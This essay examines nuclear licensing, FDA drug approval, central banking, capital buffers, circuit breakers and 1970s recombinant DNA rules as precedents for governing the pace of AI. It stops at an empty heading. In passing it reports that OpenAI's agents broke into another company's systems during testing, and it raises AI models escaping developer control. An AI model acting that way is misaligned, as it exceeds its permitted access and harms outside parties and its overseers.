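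## Licensing of nuclear reactors and new drugs

Several of the AI bills in Congress would make developers get approval before they release a model. American companies in nuclear power and medicine have worked under that kind of rule for decades. Nobody may run a reactor or sell a new drug until a government agency approves it. The company has to supply the proof, and it has to wait if the evidence is unclear.

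Both sides of the AI debate cite these licensing systems. In June 2026, Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and said the government should be able to block a release after outside testing. The same month Blake Scholl, who runs the aircraft company Boom Supersonic, replied to Representative Ro Khanna that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had halted nuclear power. If Scholl is right, a licensing agency can halt a technology without anyone having decided to do so.

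### How a reactor gets a licence

At first, one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, had to both promote and regulate civilian nuclear power. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) describes the commission's 1956 review of Fermi 1, a new type of reactor near Detroit. Before the staff had finished their review, the commission's chair promised to attend the groundbreaking. The commission then granted the permit, although its expert committee had found too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely. Part of the fuel later melted, but no radiation escaped.

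Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975, took over safety, and a separate body took over promoting nuclear power. Three of the four current AI bills would depart from this precedent by putting the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business.

The original licensing process has two stages, a permit to build and a licence to operate:

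1. The company submits a safety analysis of the design and the site, along with an environmental report.
2. The NRC's staff review the application. So does a committee of outside experts, even if the design is well understood.
3. After a mandatory hearing, the NRC decides whether to grant a construction permit.
4. Inspectors check the work while the company builds. The company submits a final safety analysis, and the NRC decides whether the plant may operate.

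A company seeking a reactor licence pays for the review by the hour, so a slow review costs it more. It also spends most of its money after it gets permission to build but before it gets permission to operate. The owners of the Shoreham plant on Long Island finished a reactor for about $6 billion and never ran it commercially, because local governments refused to take part in evacuation planning. Since 1989 companies have been able to apply instead for a combined licence, which settles most questions before construction starts.

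### Did the NRC halt nuclear power?

The best evidence for Scholl's view is that no reactor whose owner applied for a license after the NRC opened in 1975 produced power until 2023, when the third unit at the Vogtle plant in Georgia started up.

Reactor orders had collapsed by the end of the NRC's first year, before it had done much, so the timing doesn't fit the claim that the NRC caused the collapse. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and almost 30 in 1974, but only 13 in the next four years combined. Demand for electricity had grown by around 7% a year for decades, but it stalled after the oil shock of 1973. Utilities then had more plants on order than they needed, and borrowing to build them was getting more expensive. When the accident at Three Mile Island happened in March 1979, nobody had ordered a reactor since the previous year.

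A broader version of Scholl's claim, about regulation rather than the NRC, has more support. Longstreth and colleagues report that the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970, under the old commission. Its licensing and inspection caseload had grown sixfold while its staff grew by half. A court then required a full environmental review for every licence, which added about two years to the cases in progress.

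After Three Mile Island, the NRC stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980 and tightened its rules, including for plants already under construction. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the first reactor took six years to go from construction permit to operating licence, and the second took about 13, from 1974 to 1987.

Regulation's share of the extra cost is harder to determine. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examines the construction costs of 107 American reactors. Costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, although engineers usually expect costs to fall as builders learn from repetition. Costs rose even within each of the four most common designs, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

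One study split the costs of a standard nuclear plant into 61 accounts. Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the cost increase came from indirect costs, such as engineering services and on-site supervision, while the reactor design stayed the same. According to a government database from the period, costs rose because new safety rules kept arriving, designers changed their plans in response, and crews had to redo finished work. Interviews with workers found that they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools and materials or because another crew was in the way.

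Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated how much each cause added to the cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, between 1976 and 2017. Direct interference from safety checks accounted for about 30% of the increase. That is probably close to the minimum share due to regulation, since safety rules also influenced the redesigns and may have contributed to the fall in productivity. But the shell is only a few per cent of a plant's cost, so the figure doesn't necessarily apply to the rest of the plant.

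The failed revival of the 2000s is a cleaner test, because this time companies got their licences. By 2010 utilities had applied to build 28 reactors. The NRC licensed 14 of them, and companies finished two, both at Vogtle, for more than $30 billion, compared with a first estimate of $14 billion. Two more, in South Carolina, cost $9 billion before the owners abandoned them in 2017. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, blames the failure on fracking, the financial crisis and the Fukushima accident, according to the Washington Examiner's *The man leading Trump’s nuclear renaissance*. Nieh has an obvious interest in that explanation, but cheap gas and weak demand would have hurt the projects under any regulator.

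Recent reactors abroad, in France and Finland, also ran far over budget under different regulators. China, Japan and South Korea have built reactors faster than the world median since 1990, which suggests that long delays aren't inherent in the technology. However, there is little independently checked data on what those plants cost.

Falling demand, rather than the NRC, was the main reason nuclear power stalled, and high costs kept it from recovering. Regulation was one cause of the high costs, and it probably did the most damage when the rules changed halfway through construction. A limit on the pace of AI could cause similar damage, because a good limit has to change as people learn. An agency could reduce the damage by applying new rules only to training runs that haven't started, except in an emergency.

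### Telling the regulator to hurry

For years, Congress has pushed the NRC to work faster. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required it to rewrite its mission so that the NRC would not "unnecessarily" limit the use of nuclear energy, and cut the hourly fee for companies with advanced designs by more than half, to $148. In May 2025 President Trump went further with an executive order, in which he accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" and told it to revise all its rules and decide on new reactors within 18 months. A cap on fees limits what the NRC can charge if a review runs late.

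By July 2026 the NRC had more than 25 new rules under way. In March 2026 it had finalised a new licensing route for advanced reactors, which Congress had asked for in 2019. The rule was meant to save time but took seven years to write, roughly as researchers at MIT had predicted in 2018. Longstreth and colleagues favour faster licensing but warn that too much reorganisation could slow it down, since staff and companies both have to learn the new procedures.

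The NRC has also lost people and independence. Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025, the first such firing in the agency's history. ProPublica counted 443 departures and 57 arrivals between January 2025 and February 2026. It also found records of a meeting at which Cohen, an official who later became the Energy Department's chief counsel for nuclear policy, told people to assume the NRC would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do". According to E&E News' *DOGE told regulator to 'rubber stamp' nuclear*, a representative of the government's cost-cutting team had told the NRC's leaders to expect to "rubber stamp" reactors that the Energy or Defense departments had tested. The NRC's chair at the time assured senators that the agency would stay independent.

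Some of these changes may turn out well. Nuclear power has a good safety record, and an agency that takes three years to review a familiar design could surely take less. But an 18-month deadline and a shrinking staff are a bad combination, and the history of drug approval gives some idea of what can go wrong.

### How a drug gets approved

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed new drugs before sale since 1938. At first a company had to show only that its drug was safe, and it could start selling if the agency didn't object within a fixed period of at most 180 days. In 1962 Congress also required companies to prove that their drugs work, and it ended automatic approval. It also gave the FDA control over tests on people (Danzon and Keuffel, 2014, *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*).

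A drug company now starts with laboratory and animal tests, then sends the FDA the results with a plan for human trials. If the agency doesn't stop it within 30 days, it can begin. Phase 1 usually gives the drug to fewer than 100 people, mainly to find a safe dose. Phase 2 tests it on up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 randomly assigns hundreds or thousands of people to receive either the drug or a placebo or existing treatment, usually without patients or doctors knowing who got which. The company applies to sell the drug only after these trials. In the 1970s fewer than one in ten of the compounds that entered human trials reached the market.

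Trials like these limit how many people a new drug can harm while doctors know little about it. They are probably the closest existing equivalent to Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, which also starts small and rises with the evidence. But they can miss rare side effects. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including even one case. Raising that chance to 95% would require about 30,000 people. The FDA therefore approves drugs knowing that some dangers will appear only in general use, and it can later add warnings or have a drug withdrawn.

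Congress passed the 1962 law in response to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The FDA had never rejected the drug, but a reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more data until reports of the damage arrived from abroad. The Cato Institute (2024) argues that the agency would probably have approved thalidomide eventually, and cites drug researchers who think that even the 1962 rules wouldn't have kept it off the market. If so, the delay itself protected Americans, because people in other countries were already taking the drug. Regulators would learn much less from a pause in which nobody uses a technology.

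### The drugs that never arrived

The number of new drugs reaching the American market fell after 1962. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To find out how much of the fall came from the law, Peltzman built a simple model of how many drugs companies would have introduced without it. The model used the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available, and fitted the years up to 1962 well. For the years afterwards it predicted about 41 new drugs a year. Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the law. By his estimate, consumers had saved some money on drugs that didn't work but lost far more because good drugs were never introduced. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on their spending on drugs.

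This estimate leaves out safety, which Peltzman treated separately. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas point out in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that the model could not identify other causes. The FDA argued first that the number of important new drugs hadn't fallen, and later that researchers had used up the easy discoveries. The economist Stanley Lebergott thought that after thalidomide, doctors and companies would have become more careful even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

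Comparison with Britain offers a rough way to separate these explanations. Britain had similar companies and the same science, and thalidomide had done much more damage there, but British law did not require proof that a drug worked until the 1970s. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but 0.52 times as many between 1966 and 1971. If the decline had come from a lack of new discoveries or from fear after thalidomide, Britain's drug introductions should have fallen at least as sharply. Peltzman used this comparison as a check, and it is more convincing than the model, which rests on 15 yearly observations. The law probably caused a large part of the decline, though not necessarily all of it.

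A slow review can also discourage companies from developing drugs. The Mercatus Center summarises a study by Chorniy, Bailey, Civan and Maloney of drugs approved between 1999 and 2005, which found that companies were less likely to develop drugs for diseases where FDA review took longer. Some of those diseases may be harder to treat, which could also explain the pattern. But if the finding holds, an agency that controls only the last step before sale can still slow invention, because companies anticipate the delay.

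By 1979, approval of a new drug in America took 34 months, against a legal limit of six, according to the Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*. Critics called America's delay relative to Europe the "drug lag".

### What deadlines did to decisions

Under a deal Congress made with the drug industry in 1992, companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency promised to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline. The deadline was originally 12 months for an ordinary drug and later 10, and it was six months for an important advance. The agency risked losing the fees if it missed its targets.

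| Law | What the company had to prove | What happened when time ran out |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | Safety | The company could sell the drug |
| 1962 | Safety and effectiveness | The review continued |
| 1992 | Safety and effectiveness | The review continued, but the FDA risked its funding |

The deadlines Congress set for the FDA sped up drug reviews. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* gives an average review time of 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001. Patients got useful drugs more than a year earlier.

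The deadlines also changed when the agency made its decisions. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Among important drugs still under review with a six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth. Two months after the deadline, the approval rate had fallen by a factor of twelve. Approvals showed no such peak before the deadlines existed.

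Hurried decisions were associated with more safety problems. In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of drugs approved just before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a problem as serious if the company withdrew the drug for safety reasons or the FDA added its strongest warning, known as a black box.

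The FDA said it couldn't reproduce these numbers. One of its officials, Douglas Throckmorton, added that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings but said the FDA's own records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005. Of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% had serious problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others.

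The correction cut the ratio from almost five to three. That ratio reflects about 13 drugs out of 88, compared with the four or five that the lower rate would have produced. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this gap, but a few disputed warnings can change its size. The 2012 study, which covered approvals up to 2007 and controlled for the disease and the novelty of the drug, found the same pattern. Approval in the last two months before a deadline raised the odds of a later black-box warning by a factor of 3.3 and of a safety withdrawal by a factor of 6.9.

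Faster access to medicine also saves lives, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm overall. They suspect that the rush mainly damaged the last stage of a review, when the agency works out warnings and how to manage known risks. That stage is worth protecting in any AI review with a deadline. If an agency had 60 days to study a model and a penalty for taking longer, its staff would probably settle the hardest questions in the last week. Letting the agency extend the deadline without losing money, as long as it published its reasons, would reduce the pressure.

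### The bias towards delay

People blame regulators much more for the harm they allow than for the good they prevent. Someone who took a dangerous drug can testify before Congress, but when a patient dies because a good drug arrived a year late, the patient and family usually don't know that the delay was the cause. Kelsey received a presidential award for holding up thalidomide, and it's hard to think of an official who became famous for approving something a year early.

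A drug agency that gives less weight to deaths from delay than to deaths from bad drugs can wait when it should approve, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose a drug has a 95% chance of saving 1,000 lives a year and a 5% chance of killing 5,000 people before anyone notices, and that another year of testing would show which. Waiting loses 0.95 × 1,000 = 950 lives on average and saves 0.05 × 5,000 = 250, so the agency should approve the drug now. But if it counts a death from delay as only a fraction *k* of a death from a bad drug, it waits whenever 950*k* is less than 250, or *k* is below about 0.26. An agency that gives deaths from delay a fifth of the weight because they are less visible would therefore make the wrong decision, and the mistake would go unnoticed.

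With the 2020 covid vaccines, unusually, everyone could see the harm that delay would cause. *Peltzman Revisited*, a paper that returns to the 1973 estimate, finds that accelerating their approval had unprecedented net benefits.

The bias can change, however, depending on who can make themselves heard. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists protested outside the FDA because they knew exactly which drugs they were waiting for, and the agency created faster routes to approval. The NRC has faced criticism from both sides. After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission said it focused too much on licensing and too little on safety. In 1998, a senator who thought the NRC was too rigid threatened to cut its budget by a third, and within two years the agency had replaced its inspection system.

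Nuclear and drug regulators have shown that they can be too slow, but an AI regulator might well be too permissive. Delay would most directly hurt a few very rich companies, which know what each month of it costs them and can afford lobbyists. Hundreds of millions of users would also notice if a promised model didn't arrive. People whom caution saved from a disaster, meanwhile, would probably not know that they had benefited.

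The size of the possible harm matters too. If the example had a 5% chance of a million deaths instead of 5,000, waiting would save 50,000 lives on average and lose 950, and even an unbiased regulator would wait. This argument works only if the extra year of testing can reveal the danger.

### Where AI is different

An unlicensed reactor produces no electricity, and an unapproved drug treats almost nobody outside a trial. An AI model, however, can be useful to its developer long before its release, so a rule that covers only release does little to limit how fast capabilities advance.

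The construction permit and the application to start human trials, which are early steps in each system, are the better precedents for governing how fast AI capabilities advance. The trial application seems more practical. A developer could submit its test results before first using a new model in its own research, and begin using it after 30 days unless the regulator objected. Under this rule, an understaffed agency couldn't block the whole field by accident, but it also couldn't protect anyone if it had no time to read the results.

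Test results also go out of date much faster for AI. The results of a drug trial that began in 2019 still apply to the pill sold today, because the molecule hasn't changed. Amodei says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. If GPT-2, which could barely keep a story coherent for a page, had entered a process of that length in 2019, it would have come out in 2026 at the earliest. Even the FDA's ten-month review period is too long for models that hold the lead for only a month or two. Amodei also expects AI to produce more good drug candidates than regulators can handle. He wants stricter regulation of AI itself but faster review of most of what it invents, and he wants drug regulators to accept computer simulations in place of some slow experiments.

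Staged release is the feature most worth copying, and AI companies already do a version of it when they give a new model to selected customers first. But it assumes that limiting the number of users limits the harm, which is true of drugs and may not be true of AI. A drug trial of 80 people can poison at most 80 people, whereas a model can harm people who never use it. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during testing, before the public had used them. A small release would reveal a lot about ordinary mistakes, such as bad medical advice, while exposing few people to them. But for a model that can attack computer networks or escape its developer's control, even the first stage has to be safe enough, and a regulator would have to judge that without any evidence from users.

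## Central banks as a model for setting a rate

A central bank is the closest precedent for a body that would set the pace of AI, because it steers a single rate for a whole economy, while nuclear and drug regulators judge one reactor or one drug at a time. The law gives it a goal, usually low and stable inflation, and its main instrument is a short-term interest rate. A committee votes on that rate on a published timetable. The US Federal Reserve's committee normally meets eight times a year, announces its decision the same day and publishes minutes three weeks later. Politicians appoint its members but can't easily dismiss them, and Sunstein lists the Fed as an exception to the Supreme Court's recent rejection of independent agencies.

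The Fed pays interest on money that commercial banks deposit with it. No bank wants to lend for less than it can earn there without risk, so when the Fed raises this rate, other interest rates rise too. People then borrow and spend less, and firms raise their prices more slowly.

### Why politicians shouldn't set the rate

The main argument for protecting central banks from politicians starts with a 1977 paper by Kydland and Prescott. *Rules Rather than Discretion* showed that a government can do worse by taking the best action at each moment than by following a fixed rule, even if it means well and knows exactly what its actions will do. This happens because people plan around what they expect the government to do later. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

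Suppose a government doesn't want anyone to build houses on a flood plain and announces that it won't build dams to protect them. People build there anyway, because they know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the government's best choice. The government then has to pay for the dams. A law against building would have avoided the expense.

Inflation creates a similar temptation. When prices rise faster than people expected, firms hire more workers for a while. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that inflation of *x*% costs society *x*<sup>2</sup>, and that each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by an amount worth 4. If everyone expects zero inflation, a central bank that delivers 2% gains 8 from lower unemployment and loses 4 from inflation. But people can work this out, so they expect 2%. Keeping inflation at zero would then raise unemployment, at a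 cost of 8, while delivering the expected 2% costs only 4. The bank therefore delivers 2%, unemployment is no lower, and society is 4 worse off than if people had been able to trust a promise of zero.

Kydland and Prescott's remedy was a rule. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff suggested handing the decision to an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the example, a banker who gave inflation twice the weight the public does would set it at 1%, and society would lose only 1. Governments took up the idea of independence, and *Estimating the Effect of Central Bank Independence on Inflation* (2020) counts 266 reforms to central banks' legal independence between 1985 and 2012.

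An AI regulator would face the flood-plain problem. Suppose it limits the size of training runs and a company spends $5 billion on a larger one anyway. Once the model exists and customers want it, the regulator will be tempted to allow it, and the company knows this. Enforcing the limit before training starts avoids the temptation.

Patents, another of Kydland and Prescott's examples, involve the opposite temptation. Once someone has invented a product, society gains most by letting everyone copy it, but then few people would pay to develop the next one. Similarly, a regulator might promise faster development to companies with better safeguards, then keep the limit tight after they had paid for the safeguards. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive limit avoids this problem only if the regulator resists lobbying.

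### Does independence lower inflation?

Early evidence favored central bank independence. Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared 16 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Countries with politically controlled central banks tended to have higher and more variable inflation. Independence seemed to make little difference to growth or unemployment. The inflation figures cover 1955 to 1988, according to Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*.

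Campillo and Miron's *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (1997) challenged this finding with data on 62 countries from 1973 to 1994. In the 18 high-income countries, greater independence went with lower inflation but explained only about 5% of the differences in inflation between them. A country whose central bank was one standard deviation more independent than average had inflation about 1.2 percentage points lower, in a group that averaged about 7%. In the other 44 countries, those with more independent central banks had higher inflation, although this could be chance.

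Campillo and Miron then controlled for other differences, such as openness to trade, political stability, public debt and past inflation. The effect in the rich countries fell by half and was no longer distinguishable from zero. But this test could have missed a real effect, because they were estimating the effects of nine characteristics from only 18 countries, and one of the nine was inflation between 1948 and 1972, which an independent central bank may have kept low.

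Adam Posen raised a more serious objection, that a powerful financial industry opposed to inflation may lead politicians both to make the central bank independent and to support low inflation. Once he controlled for that industry's opposition, independence no longer predicted inflation. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* similarly warns that such studies may have found only the proximate cause of low inflation. It adds that some samples mix periods of fixed and floating exchange rates, when central banks perform quite differently. Alesina and Summers's data include both kinds of period.

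More recent evidence is also unfavourable. Marginal Revolution's *What matters for central banks?* (2025) quotes a study of 37 advanced economies in which the overall quality of a country's institutions predicted how well its central bank performed, and the bank's independence had no significant effect. But most rich countries had made their central banks independent by then, so there was less variation to study.

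Taking away a central bank's independence can still do damage. Turkey's president, who wanted lower interest rates, dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021. The bank cut its rate from 19% to 14% in late 2021 while inflation was rising, and inflation passed 80% the next year.

Independence probably helps when politicians mostly respect it, but the law alone doesn't make them do so. If Congress can't protect AI commissioners from dismissal, the loss may therefore be smaller than the early studies suggested. Congress could still require the commissioners to vote on fixed dates and publish their forecasts and reasons. *Central Bank Transparency and Inflation* (2023) finds that more transparent central banks have lower and less volatile inflation, after controlling for other causes.

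### Capital buffers

Finance also has tools that tighten or stop activity largely by rule. One is the countercyclical capital buffer, which regulators introduced after the 2008 crisis. When credit is growing fast, banks have to fund more of their lending with shareholders' money, which can absorb losses in a downturn. The buffer normally ranges from 0% to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, so a bank with €100 billion of such assets needs up to €2.5 billion more capital.

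Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, sets the country's countercyclical capital buffer every quarter. Under the international rules in the Bank for International Settlements' *Countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB)*, a country announces an increase up to 12 months ahead so that banks can adjust. A cut takes effect immediately so that banks can keep lending in a crisis.

The long notice makes timing difficult. Denmark's Systemic Risk Council explains in *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer* that it prefers to start raising the buffer early, because risks can appear late in the data and an increase then needs another year to take effect. According to the BIS's *Range of practices in implementing a positive cycle neutral countercyclical capital buffer*, a growing number of countries aim to keep the buffer above zero even when risks look normal.

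Some of the best evidence on whether such buffers work comes from Spain, which introduced a similar one in 2000. Gabriel Jiménez and colleagues found that it helped a great deal in the crisis, when firms got about 9 percentage points more credit if their banks had entered it with one point more in reserve. But it did little to slow firms' borrowing during the boom, because firms whose banks lent less could borrow elsewhere. A limit on one AI developer could likewise do little to slow AI overall, because customers and researchers could move to its rivals.

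The buffer's timing is also wrong for AI. Regulators tighten it slowly, with 12 months' notice, and release it at once, because banks need looser rules in a crisis. After a dangerous jump in AI capabilities, regulators would need to tighten the rules quickly, since several generations of models could arrive within 12 months.

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) adapts the buffer to models that AI companies use internally. When capabilities advance quickly across the industry, companies would have to do more testing and auditing and isolate their models more strictly. The main trigger is a "Capability Surge Index", which tracks the growth rate of the leading laboratories' combined "effective compute-at-risk". For each model, this is effective training compute multiplied by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously the model acts and one for how many systems and users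 it can affect. A public coordinator would have to respond openly to the index but could decide against tightening. Mehta would measure growth over weeks or a few quarters, but a sufficiently alarming test result could trigger tighter rules at once.

The index is flawed because Mehta scores autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed models in the industry. If every company's models became twice as autonomous in a year, their scores would stay the same and the index would show only the growth in compute. Mehta would supplement it with benchmark trends and tests for dangerous capabilities, which might end up providing most of the useful information.

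Companies would also have an incentive to manipulate their scores. Banks have done this by choosing favourable assumptions when they estimate their own risks. Regulators responded by setting a floor for a bank's own estimate of its risk-weighted assets, at 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. Mehta proposes standard scoring tables for AI that would serve the same purpose.

### Circuit breakers

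American stock exchanges stop trading automatically when prices crash. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* lists three thresholds, which are one-day falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500 index. The first two halt trading for 15 minutes if they occur before 3:25 p.m., and the third closes the market for the day. Moomoo's *What is Circuit Breakers?* counts five market-wide halts, one in October 1997 and four in March 2020.

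The 1997 halt went badly. Exchanges then stopped trading for 30 minutes if the Dow Jones index fell 350 points, which by that time was less than 5% of the index. After trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in about 25 minutes, which closed the market early. The next year, regulators approved much higher thresholds because of concern that early halts might cause panic selling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading*. China fared worse in January 2016, when it introduced halts at falls of 5% and 7% and investors rushed to sell before the second threshold. On the fourth day, the market closed after less than half an hour of trading, and regulators suspended the system that night.

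The American halts of 2020 went better, in that the market never reached the 13% threshold. But nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts. In 2021 the New York Stock Exchange asked the SEC to make the rules permanent.

A threshold for AI could go out of date as the Dow's did. Training runs keep growing, so a fixed limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations will cover a growing number of ordinary models. A known threshold could also cause a rush, because a company that expected a halt in March would want to start its largest training run in February. Mehta recommends gradual, predictable steps for this reason.

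### A central bank for AI

A proposal on the web forum LessWrong would create a "global central bank for AI". The bank would aim to let AI automate about 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points of the world economy each year. The author thinks current progress is largely fine but fears exponential growth, and wants to make growth linear before it becomes too fast.

At a target of 0.5 percentage points a year, automating a fifth of the economy would take 40 years. At 0.6 points, going from 2% to 50% would take 80 years. If AI's share started at 2% and doubled every year, it would pass a fifth in less than four years. A fixed target also becomes stricter in relative terms as AI's share grows. Adding half a point is 25% growth when AI does 2% of the economy's work, but only 2.5% when it does 20%. The bank would therefore need the power to raise its target if AI proved safe.

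#### Measuring automation

The author prefers economic indicators to benchmarks because they seem more objective and harder to game. But automation is difficult to measure, partly because it makes things cheaper. Suppose a service makes up 1% of the world economy and AI takes it over at a tenth of the old price. At the old prices, AI has automated 1% of the economy, which is two years' quota. At the new prices, the service is about 0.1% of the economy, or a fifth of one year's quota. The bank would have to choose between figures that differ by a factor of ten.

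It would also have to decide how to count work that people do with AI's help. Narayanan and Kapoor put such work at 0.5% to 3.5% of hours in America, a gap equal to six years at the target rate. Unemployment is easier to measure, but it also rises in ordinary recessions, and it can stay low while AI takes over a lot of work if people find other jobs.

Even an accurate measure would miss the most important change in the pace of AI capabilities. Suppose the AI companies employ 10,000 researchers at $1 million each. Their combined pay is $10 billion, about 0.01% of the world economy, so AI could take over all their work and use up only 2% of one year's quota. Because the target governs the pace of adoption, the bank could meet it every year while recursive self-improvement accelerated rapidly inside a few laboratories.

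#### Finding an instrument

The author leaves the choice of instrument to further research, but suggests that limiting hardware could prevent a rapid intelligence explosion. A tax would be closer to an interest rate, since the bank could raise or lower it at each meeting. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) proposes taxing each task that a firm automates. A firm that replaces its workers reduces their spending, which hurts both the firm itself and others. In an industry of ten equal firms, each bears a tenth of the damage it causes, and the tax would charge it for the other nine tenths. The government could set the rate from industry-wide data, but to collect the tax it would have to know how much each firm had automated.

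Taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, would be easier than taxing automation. *Position* (2026) rates a token tax as highly auditable and an automation levy as hard to audit. But a tax on tokens that customers buy would slow adoption without affecting an AI company's own research.

Permits would give the bank more control. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes Plan A, a proposal for countries to cap their total production of robots and computing power. Governments would auction tradable permits and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. Permits would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax because companies would have to buy them before building anything. This is the nearest equivalent to a central bank's power, since all developers would need something that only governments could issue.

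A cap on chips doesn't set the amount of automation, because better algorithms get more work out of each chip. Central banks have had a similar problem. Milton Friedman wanted the money supply to grow by a fixed percentage each year, because he thought policymakers knew too little to do better, as the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains. Several central banks adopted targets for money growth in the 1970s and later dropped them, largely because the relationship between money and spending kept changing. The relationship between chips and automation would probably change faster.

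### Where the analogy breaks down

A central bank controls its own instrument because it creates the money that commercial banks use to pay each other, but its influence on output and prices is modest. *An Analysis of Monetary Policy Evidence and Theory through Meta-Analyses* (Fernández Salguero, 2025) reports estimates from 409 studies of the effect of a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates. After a correction for journals' preference for striking results, output falls by about 0.25% within two years, and prices fall by about 0.15% after four or five. The uncorrected figures are 1% and 0.75%. If central banks have overestimated the effect of an instrument they have used for decades, an AI body should expect its estimates for a new instrument to be badly wrong.

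Central banks also get a new inflation figure every month, usually from a separate statistics agency, but they can still react late. American inflation reached 5% in May 2021, and the Fed first raised rates ten months later. On the trend since 2024, the best AI models gain about 12 points on Epoch's index in ten months.

An AI body would have no agreed index. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment" and that systems change between measurements. Recent readings of the pace differ even between leading laboratories. Kornbluh (2026) reports in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that METR found Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. Google DeepMind had seen no acceleration in its own research. A committee setting one rate for the whole industry would therefore have to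 decide how much weight to give each laboratory.

Mistakes are also easier to repair in finance than in AI. As Mehta points out, a central bank can lend freely to stop a panic when the buffers fail, but nobody has an equivalent remedy once a misaligned AI system has spread.

An AI body could copy central banks' voting timetable and published reasons now, but it isn't ready to fine-tune a rate. A fixed rule would be easier for it to administer. Kornbluh wants Congress to give an AI agency specific duties and deadlines, with default rules that take effect automatically if the agency misses a deadline. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984, when it banned companies from dumping untreated waste on land after set dates unless regulators had written treatment standards by then. An AI law could cap computing power for capability research from a set date, and let the agency change the cap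 only after it had published a measure of how fast capabilities are advancing and explained how the new cap would affect that pace.

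## Recombinant DNA research and citizen panels

Politicians give central banks their goals, but no legislature has set a goal for the pace of AI. Setting one would mean deciding how much risk people should accept. Biologists faced a similar decision about their own research in the 1970s, when they learned to combine DNA from different species, and they mostly made it themselves. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, a panel of residents also had a say.

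### The moratorium and Asilomar

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from one organism to DNA from another. By 1973 they could put it into bacteria, which copied it each time they divided. The usual host was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Some biologists feared that an altered strain could escape and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics.

In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to postpone two kinds of experiments. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, to set up a committee on the risks. The NIH created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee on 7 October, according to the National Organization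 for Rare Disorders' *NIH/Recombinant DNA Program*.

About 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to replace the moratorium with containment barriers that got stronger as the estimated danger rose, but still ruled out a few experiments. The moratorium had lasted seven months, and as far as anyone knows every laboratory had observed it.

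In June 1976 the NIH turned this plan into guidelines. As the NIH official Talbot explains, the guidelines gave each type of experiment a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment. The physical levels ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory of the kind used for the deadliest viruses. Biological containment relied on weakened bacteria. At the middle biological level, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory, so at most ten would survive a spill of a billion.

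The guidelines delayed some experiments until a university had built the right laboratory or someone had bred a weak enough strain of bacteria. This slowed the science, but the guidelines set no limit on how fast it could advance.

### How the limits loosened

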